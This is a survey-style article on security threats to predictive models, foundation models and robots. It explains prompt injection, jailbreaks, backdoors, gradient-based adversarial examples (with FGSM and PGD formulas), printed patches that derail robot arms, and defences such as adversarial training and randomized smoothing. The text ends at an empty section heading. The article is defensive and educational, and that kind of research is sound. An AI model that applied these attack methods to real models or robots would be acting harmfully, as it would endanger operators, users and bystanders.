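# How security threats to AI systems change from small predictive models to foundation models to robots

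## The three kinds of AI system and what an attacker wants from them

AI security is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and of defences against them. Some of these attacks are ordinary computer crime, such as stealing a password or breaking into the server that runs a model. Others work only because the target learned its behaviour from data. For example, a spammer who finds out which words a mail filter treats as signs of spam can avoid those words and get past the filter without touching its code. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 preprints on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

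A failure of an AI system is a security failure when someone intends to cause it. If a robot hits a box because it failed to detect it in poor light, that is a safety failure. It is also a security failure if the robot missed the box because someone had stuck a specially computed pattern on it, even though the collision may be identical. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

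An attacker's options depend on what the system takes in, what it puts out and who can reach it. On that basis, AI systems fall into three kinds: small predictive models, large foundation models, and robots. This order is not chronological, since industrial robots were in use decades before foundation models, and no kind has replaced another. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most industrial applications of AI still used predictive models in 2025. A single robot may contain both predictive and foundation models.

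### Predictive models

A predictive model does one task. Its input has a fixed form, such as an email, a photograph or a row of figures about a loan applicant, and its output is a label or a number. A developer trains the model on examples, usually with the right answers attached, then deploys it on new cases.

Few outsiders can access such a model directly, but many can supply its input. Anyone can send mail to a spam filter, for example, and if the operator retrains the filter on incoming mail, every sender slightly influences what it learns. A company that rents out its model over the internet gives attackers another route, because customers can send many queries and study the answers.

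The early attacks took place in this setting. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues date the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) then set out a general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and illustrated it with SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

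Taxonomies of that period classified attacks by whether the attacker alters the training process or only exploits a trained model, whether the aim is to get hostile input in or keep legitimate input out, and whether the target is one particular message or any message. These choices are independent, so they give at least eight classes. In one class, a rival firm sends a filter misleading training mail so that it will block a specific bid. In another, a spammer rewords an advertisement until it gets through. The direct effect in every class is a wrong label, and any harm depends on what people or other software do next.

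### Foundation models and agents

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data, much of it from the internet, and that others then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known examples. The input can be any text, and in many models any image. The output may be an essay, a summary or a computer program.

This openness creates a weakness that a spam filter does not have. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling the model to recommend a certain shop. Nothing in the form of the input marks the user's sentence as an instruction and the page's sentence as content. An attack that gets the model to follow such third-party text is called a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection,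 an attack on databases in which data that a visitor types into a form runs as a command.

An agent is a foundation model that calls tools over several steps. The model's output names a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and ordinary software runs it. The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The model's output therefore has effects beyond the conversation, and a stranger may have written the results that the model reads.

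Many people can reach a foundation model, including its users, people who write the web pages and documents it reads, and owners of the sites from which developers collect training data. Several organisations usually share the work of gathering data, training, hosting and building applications, and an attacker can get in through any of them. Researchers at Stanford University, who coined the term foundation model in 2021, compared such models to operating systems because many applications depend on one shared layer, which makes that layer a single point of failure.

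Vassilev and colleagues organise their taxonomy around this change. One branch covers attacks on the inputs, training data and privacy of predictive AI, and the other, for generative AI, also covers malicious prompts and prompt injection. There is no separate branch for robots. The two categories sometimes overlap, since a language model can also do a predictive job such as judging whether a review is favourable. It is still vulnerable to prompt injection when it does this, because a review can contain instructions. The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy appears to be the current one, as NIST's publication page lists no successor.

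### Robots and the control loop

A robot takes in a task and readings from cameras, microphones, laser rangefinders and joint sensors, and it sends commands to motors. A bad answer on a screen can often be withdrawn, but *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that physical consequences may be irreversible.

Robots predate foundation models, and many still don't use them. Ma and colleagues trace their history from the industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s, which repeated fixed movements under hand-written rules. Engineers then added learned components for particular jobs, such as recognising objects, but kept the rest of the design. From the 2010s some robots learned to go directly from sensor readings to actions, and in the 2020s engineers began using foundation models to interpret instructions and plan. Many robots still use small predictive models for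 perception, including some whose planner is a large language model. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with foundation models, names YOLO, a widely used object detector, as a typical tool for turning raw camera images into structured observations. Attacks on object detectors are therefore also a threat to the robots that use them.

Whatever its parts, a robot works in a control loop, the repeated cycle in which it senses, decides, acts and senses the result:

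> task and observation → world state → plan → action → new observation → world state → …

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a cup in the sink. The camera supplies an observation, and perception software turns that image into a world state, a record of which objects are present and where. A planner breaks the task into steps: go to the table, grasp the cup, carry it to the sink. For the current step, another component chooses an action, such as moving the gripper to a given point, and a controller calculates the joint movements needed. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the loop repeats. Because each new picture depends on the last movement, an error can grow from one loop to the next.

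Liu and colleagues give a fuller version of the chain. The robot forms its world state from the user's task, the current observation, its memory, and any documents it has retrieved. The model's internal reasoning is an additional link between the world state and the plan. The action changes the robot's own condition and then that of its surroundings, which the next observation records. At each link, one component uses another's output as trusted input.

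In some robots, an engineer can inspect these intermediate products. SayCan, which Gong and colleagues list, uses a language model to plan and a separate learned policy to move. In Code as Policies, also on their list, a language model writes a short program that calls ready-made control functions, and a person or an automated checker can read the program before it runs. A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, turns camera images and a written task directly into robot actions. It may never produce a readable world state or plan, so the action itself may be the first thing a checker can inspect.

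Anyone who can reach the models inside a robot, or stand in front of it, can try to attack it. Attackers can also target the robot's internal messages, which travel through middleware, the software that connects its components (the Robot Operating System, ROS, is the common example). Some of these messages also go to cloud services or other robots.

### What attackers want

Four properties cover most of what an attacker may try to break. Integrity means that the system does what it should, confidentiality means that its secrets stay secret, and availability means that it works when needed. Privacy means that the system neither exposes people's data nor lets others infer it.

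| Property | Predictive model | Foundation model or agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Markings on a stop sign make an image classifier report a speed limit | Text on a web page makes a chatbot recommend a fraudulent product | A printed sign diverts a robot from its owner's task |
| Confidentiality | A customer's many queries yield a working copy of a rented model | A user extracts the developer's hidden instructions | An eavesdropper infers from encrypted traffic which operation a robot is performing |
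| Availability | Poisoned training mail makes a spam filter block ordinary mail | A document sets the model a long, pointless task before it may answer | An attack freezes a robot arm in mid-task |
| Privacy | An outsider works out that a patient's record was in the training data | A model recites a private email address from its training data | A vacuum cleaner's laser rangefinder picks up speech in the room |

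Most of the examples for predictive models and foundation models appear in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The examples for robots come from work surveyed by Gong and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

Terminology varies between fields. Vassilev and colleagues, like most machine-learning researchers, treat confidentiality as part of privacy, which puts model theft and the exposure of a patient's data under the same heading. These threats deserve separate rows because they need different defences. For example, differential privacy, a training method that limits what anyone can learn about a single record, gives no guarantee against model theft.

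Generative AI also brought an attacker goal that does not fit the old properties well. A jailbreak is user input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The model does what the user asks, against the developer's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues put this goal in a separate category, misuse. Under the definition above, it is a breach of integrity, as long as we specify whose idea of "what it should do" counts. That question is harder to leave open for a robot, because its movements may endanger someone who is neither the user nor the developer.

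### What attackers know and what they can reach

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some attackers fall in between and may know a model's general design but not its weights, or which skills a robot can call. A white-box attack requires a lot of knowledge about the system, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study it because it tests a system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defences are in place. Black-box attacks are more practical because they use the same interface as everyone else.

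Keeping a model's weights secret helps, but outsiders can still do more than guess at how to attack it. An attacker who has copied the model through its public interface can study the copy at leisure, and malicious prompts computed on a freely downloadable model sometimes work on a closed one.

Anyone who claims that a defence works therefore has to state which attacker they assume. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so developers mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work in tests. A defence that passes tests against a black-box attacker may still fail against an attacker who has the model's weights.

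An attacker's knowledge of a model does not determine what they can physically or technically do. Someone who has downloaded an open model may know every parameter but be far from any robot that runs it, while a warehouse visitor who knows nothing about the model may still be able to hold up a sign in front of one.

Access to training lets an attacker add or alter examples, or publish a tampered model for others to build on. Any customer has query access. With foundation models, an attacker can instead edit a document that the model will later read, without sending a query. Some attacks need access at two different times. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. To use one, the attacker usually tampers with training first and must then get the trigger in front of the finished model.

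Physical presence already mattered for predictive models with cameras. Researchers have, for example, made face recognition misidentify people who wear specially designed glasses. For a robot in a shop, physical presence may be the easiest kind of access to get, because the owner cannot stop customers from showing the robot things. But a printed pattern has to work from whatever angle and distance, and in whatever lighting, the robot sees it. An attacker with network access may not need to fool a model. Liu and colleagues describe a system-level attacker who reaches the robot's internal messages, its login credentials, its cloud services or the messages it exchanges with other robots.

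### Entry point, path and harm

An attack often does its damage away from the point where the attacker got in. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an attack by four items, $\langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$: the first boundary the attacker breaches, the method, the path the effect takes through the system, and the final effect.

An attacker can misdirect a delivery robot by placing a sign with a written order along its route. The camera works properly and the robot reads the text correctly, but it treats the text as a command, adds it to its plan, and drives somewhere it should not. An attacker could also shine a light into the camera so that the robot misjudges where the road is. The robot may end up in the same place, but this attack enters through the sensor. The two attacks need different defenses, because better cameras would not stop the robot from obeying the sign, and a rule about who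 may give orders would not stop the light from interfering with the camera.

A backdoor also separates entry and harm in time. The attacker plants it during training, perhaps months before deployment, even if the trigger is an object on a kitchen table. Gong and colleagues likewise sort studies by where a risk enters rather than where its effect appears. They file a backdoored VLA under the model and a tampered robot software package under the supporting infrastructure, though both could cause the same dangerous movement.

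Liu and colleagues sorted 58 attack studies up to August 2026 by which of twelve possible entry surfaces, from training data to motor control, each one touched. A study can touch more than one surface. Perception and the interface through which a model issues actions each appear in 29 studies, the robot's world state in 4, and its memory and other stored context in 2. Liu and colleagues warn that these figures show where researchers have looked, not how often real attackers use each route.

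A malicious request to a robot can fail in at least three ways. The model may refuse it, the planner may not produce a plan that serves it, or the robot may be unable to carry out the plan, for example because it lacks the skill or the object is out of reach. Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Liu and colleagues argue that this rate overstates the physical danger if the stated goal is only that the model did not refuse.

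Ma and colleagues argue that many robot failures come from mismatches between components and can happen without any single component being at fault. A plan can make sense in words but ignore friction or force. An action that is harmless in one position can be dangerous in another. If they are right, an attacker could do harm through a chain of steps that would each pass inspection, and a study that traces the attack only as far as the robot's plan would miss the harm.

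## Small input changes that make a model err

An attacker can make a predictive model give a wrong answer by changing its input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the computed change an adversarial perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. The attacker only has to know or guess which way to change the input, and then submit it. The attack requires no access to the training data or the software around the model.

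### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and classifies the input by the score's sign. Suppose such a classifier uses 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and one image has a score of 0.8. An attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 1.0, to −0.2, which changes the classification.

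Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because some of the changes would raise it and others would lower it. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail against a perturbation that someone has computed.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ features, weights of average magnitude $m$ and a change of at most $\epsilon$ per feature, an attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than $\epsilon$. When they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate of a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

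### Gradient attacks

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. An attacker who can read its weights can instead calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast a small change would raise the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is). Developers use the same calculation in training, where they adjust the weights to lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues leave the weights alone and adjust the image to raise it:

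$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one gradient calculation. It caused a small neural network that read handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have helped little.

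Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version tend to lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The linear argument is exact for linear classifiers and led to an attack that works, but it seems at best an incomplete account of why deep networks fail.

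If the loss curves, one long step can miss the most damaging point nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many short steps and recalculated the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted one if a step goes too far. A common rule limits the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. Under that rule, Mądry and colleagues ran up to 20 steps of size 2. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

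"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together. The paper conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though the experiment could not rule out rare points with a far higher loss.

Undefended networks have almost no resistance to attacks of this strength. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists an undefended one for comparison. That model correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but none of them under attack with the 8/255 bound.

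### Transfer to models the attacker cannot see

Both formulas require the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who doesn't have them, can train a substitute model for the same task, compute the perturbation on the substitute and submit the result to the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different designs, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

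Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective an attacker is when working this way. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, using seven steps for each attack.

| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On the target itself | 50.0% |
| On a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| On a copy without the defence | 86.0% |

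Keeping the weights secret therefore gave this network some protection, but how much depended on what the attacker could guess. An attacker who knew the design and training method could still lower its accuracy by 23 points, while one who used an undefended copy had very little effect. Attacks seem to transfer when a perturbation that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues found that in larger networks the gradients of source and target matched less closely and attacks transferred less well.

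An attacker can also work without a substitute model by sending the target many slightly different images and keeping the changes that bring it closer to an error. An operator may notice or limit these queries.

### Adversarial training

If a model fails on perturbed images, its developer can train it on perturbed images. Random noise is no use for this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% or more of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples brought the rate down to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

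$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low on average. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the results, keeps the correct labels and updates the weights. Seven steps of PGD add seven gradient calculations to every update, so the method takes a lot of computation.

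Mądry and colleagues found that training succeeds only if the attack used in it is strong and the network is large. When the permitted change was large, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. The network has to be large because it must give the same answer throughout a small region around each image. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

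In principle, the min-max problem offers a guarantee. If the worst loss for an image were low enough, no permitted perturbation could change the label the model gives it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, and PGD finds only the worst point it reaches. After adversarial training, a developer therefore knows only that certain attacks failed.

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks where someone has found them. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model classified 73.71% of test images correctly under attacks within the 8/255 bound, and 93.68% without an attack. The model's developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. The entry for Mądry and colleagues got 44.04% under attack, so the field has gained about 30 points. No entry on the list is more recent than 2024.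 On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench gets 42.66% under attack and 75.22% without.

Defences lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the measured loss depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's undefended model, but that model is a much smaller network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with several kinds of undefended model. The best undefended model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%, nearly six points above the leading entry. Where Bunzel could find an undefended model of exactly the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. These averages include older and weaker defences. Still, an operator who uses a defence accepts some loss of accuracy on the great majority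 of inputs, which nobody has tampered with.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can pass a test with PGD just by making damaging perturbations harder for PGD to find. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the formula gives the attacker no direction to follow. Damaging perturbations still exist, because a change large enough to push pixels over a rounding threshold still reaches the network.

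In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke published defences with stronger attacks (cited in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but calculates the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. If the defence changes the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Both are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designs them with knowledge of the defence.

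RobustBench records several defences whose accuracy fell further when they were tested with a different attack. One replaced the usual operations inside a network with a rule that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer attack. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was tested on perturbations computed against the model its developers had built it from. When perturbations from another model reduce accuracy more than a direct attack does, the direct attack was probably not following a useful gradient. Four more published defences on the list have an accuracy of 1.35% or less under attack.

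Smaller corrections can change the ranking. A model with MeanSparse, an operator that developers add after adversarial training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on RobustBench. An attack that replaced the operator with a smooth version lowered the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and still describes it as the most robust model.

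### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for large neural networks. Cohen and colleagues instead built a new classifier around the network and proved a guarantee for that classifier.

Their method, randomized smoothing, takes any classifier $f$ and adds random noise to the input many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

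$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value. If $f$ returns the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the answer of $g$ cannot change within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

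where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is an $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, with noise of 0.25, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up probability of 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.125 \times 2.56 \approx 0.32$. Moving 1,000 pixel values by 0.01 each, as in the linear example, gives a distance of 0.316, so this certificate would just cover it.

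The proof asks how bad $f$ could be. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and all that is known about $f$ is how it votes on the original cloud. In the case of two classes, the worst possible $f$ has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. For a shift of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, its vote for the original class falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

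This stays above one half if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is again 0.32 in the example. Any actual $f$ with the same votes does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest anyone can certify from the vote probabilities alone.

Smoothing does not fix a classifier whose decision boundary is already close to the image. In the linear example above, the image with a score of 0.8 is only 0.25 from the boundary. Smoothing a linear classifier does not change its answers, so the certificate would correctly extend only 0.25 from the image. In practice, developers train $f$ on noisy images so that more of its votes go to the same class.

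Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

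These radii are small for a whole photograph. RobustBench lets attackers change every pixel value of an ImageNet picture by up to 4/255. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. For the 8/255 bound on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists one model with a different kind of proof. Its provable accuracy is 32.24%, less than half of what the leading model achieves in tests, and its accuracy without an attack is only 44.73%.

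The probabilities in the formula also have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify a radius, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier declines to answer when the vote is close, and an attacker can exploit this by computing a perturbation that splits the vote, which makes the system less available without making its answer wrong.

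### Images given to multimodal models

A multimodal foundation model accepts images along with text and usually answers in text. Its image input has the same weakness as that of a classifier, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and a white-box attacker can follow the gradient. The goal is different. The attacker chooses a piece of text $y^*$ and looks for the permitted perturbation that makes it most likely:

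$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid x+\delta,\, q\big)$$

where $q$ is the question that accompanies the image. The chosen text might be a false description of the picture or the opening of an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. If the user supplies the image, the perturbation can serve as a jailbreak. If a stranger has posted it on a web page that an agent reads, it can do the work of a prompt injection. Text is harder to attack in this way, since there is no such thing as a slightly different letter, though attackers have found optimised text suffixes that work.

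Researchers can still count wrong answers when a model only has to say whether a traffic light is red. But a model asked to describe a street could give thousands of acceptable answers. A description may be acceptable without a parked car but not without a cyclist. Defences have the same problem with open-ended answers. Adversarial training needs a correct answer to train towards. Randomized smoothing needs a fixed list of classes so that it can pick the most common one across noisy copies of the input, but a hundred noisy copies of a photograph may each produce a different sentence.

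The limit on how much an attacker may change the input also loses its clear meaning. Real attackers do not have to respect an 8/255 bound, and someone who sticks a printed patch on an object ignores it. Researchers adopted such bounds for classifiers because a picture within them still shows the same thing, so a new label must be an error. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But if a model must never give instructions for a bomb, giving them is a failure whatever the input was, and there is no obvious reason to limit the change.

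### Whether the problem has become harder

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion from this loss of definition. Carlini, one of the four researchers, had helped break the gradient-hiding defences. The researchers describe even the bounded image problem as largely unsolved after a decade, and they expect language models to be worse because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

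Rando and colleagues argue that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers mainly because strong attacks on them are harder to find automatically. An automated attack on an image classifier finds more damaging inputs than a person would, so a defender can run it to estimate how vulnerable the classifier is. Against language models, they report, people still find better attacks than programs do, which leaves defenders without an easy way to produce strong attacks for training or testing. Some attackers can also change the model itself, for instance by training it further on harmful examples. Researchers did not study this for image classifiers, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate. It is a serious attack on a downloadable language model because the attacker wants harmful answers and can accept a model that gets worse at other tasks.

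Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate because someone has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing useful, and attackers may be able to fool the judge too. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a near-perfect score just because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. It is equally hard to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, which matters because a model that refuses everything would count as safe. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

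Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has finally taken up the real problem, after years of studying a convenient simplification. They accept that this may explain part of the difficulty, but it does not help anyone measure progress. They suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should study narrow, formal versions of the problem, as the field did with bounded image perturbations. The history of RobustBench supports this suggestion. Its rise from 44% to 74% is meaningful because every entry faced the same bound and much the same attacks, and because later attackers could correct the inflated scores.

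Another reply is that stopping a jailbreak should be easier than making a classifier robust. A classifier has to keep telling cats from guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues respond that a harmful request can be split into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say.

The best-supported reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this is probably true on average, but maintain that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers under a determined attack. This makes the paper's subtitle stronger than its argument, because a defence that stops most casual attackers is progress for the people it protects, though it helps much less where one successful attack is enough. Developers also combine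 several safeguards around a model. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but object that outsiders can no longer test such a system rigorously.

When a model uses tools, it is again easy to check whether some attacks succeeded. If an attacker wants an agent to send an email that its user never asked for, researchers can check whether the email went out, without a judge to decide whether it was harmful. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this for prompt injection. But there is still no limit on the text that the attacker may write.

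## Attacks through a robot's surroundings and sensors

An attacker usually cannot edit a robot's camera images, so they have to put something in front of the camera or send a signal into another sensor. A printed pattern can be easy to see, since few people would take a colourful sticker for an attack. But the attacker cannot control which pixel values reach the model, as they could by editing an image file.

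### What a printed pattern has to survive

Liu and colleagues list viewing angle, distance, occlusion, lighting and motion as constraints on physical attacks. A square sticker looks like a trapezium from the side. From far away, its fine detail merges into a few pixels, and the robot's own arm may cover part of it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera with automatic exposure may record the same ink as lighter or darker at different times. Any of these effects can spoil an attack pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

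The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attacker looks for the pattern $\delta$ that does the most damage on average over many random changes:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,g}\Big[L\big(\pi(x \oplus g(\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a camera image, $g$ is a random change of angle, size, brightness or blur, and $\oplus$ means pasting the changed pattern into the image. As before, $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct output, and $\pi$ the model. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step they draw a few images and a few changes, calculate the gradient for each combination, and adjust the pattern in the average direction.

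Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 10 from one angle in ten and has no effect from the others, while a second raises it by 3 from every angle. The method selects the second pattern because its average increase is 3, compared with 1 for the first, even though the first is far stronger at the angles where it works.

The attacker's list of changes limits how good the result can be. In *TRAP*, an attack on robot arms, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured some of the changes in advance. They trained a small network to predict how printed colours would look to the camera and calculated how a flat sheet on the table would map onto the image. An attacker who has never had access to the site would have to guess both.

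### The stop-sign experiments

The best-known physical attack on a predictive model used a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed a perturbation meant to work in photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles. They limited it to a few blocks that could pass for graffiti and put these on a real sign as black and white stickers. They wanted a road-sign classifier to classify the sign as a 45 speed limit sign. The classifier did so in 100% of the images from the lab tests and 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

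The classifier only labeled signs that the researchers had already cropped from the images. A complete driving system also has to find the sign, and it can combine many frames before it acts, so these figures do not measure how often a car would have failed to stop.

### Patches that disrupt movement

A robot model returns movements, and a slightly wrong movement may do no harm. OpenVLA, the openly available VLA that most of these studies attack, outputs seven values at each step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks each position and rotation value from 256 levels spaced about 0.007 apart. An attack that shifts a value by one level makes the output wrong, but the arm will probably still pick up the object.

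*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines attack goals that take the size of the error into account. One goal pushes each of the robot's action values towards the end of its range farthest from the correct value. Another forces a chosen value, such as zero movement along one axis. The attacker needs the model's gradients and puts a single fixed patch in view of the camera.

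The researchers tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, running each task 50 times. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of runs without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the strongest patch. A patch designed to produce any wrong level caused almost as many failures when it was computed on simulator images. When the researchers instead computed patches on recordings of real robots and pasted them into the simulator, the "any wrong level" patch caused failures in 56.4% of runs on LIBERO's object tasks, and the "farthest value" patch in 100%. The tables label these runs "physical", but they used no real robot.

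Some of the patches closely resembled the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data showed too few robots from too few camera positions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the visual features that a model computes with and without a patch, and finds strong robot-like features where the patch is. If a patch makes the model locate its own arm incorrectly, that would explain how one motionless sticker can disturb so many different movements.

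Later attacks need less access. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed patch computed from only the beginning of a robot's run still disrupted the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that an attacker can optimise without gradients by querying the model and observing the actions it predicts.

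### Transfer to other robot models

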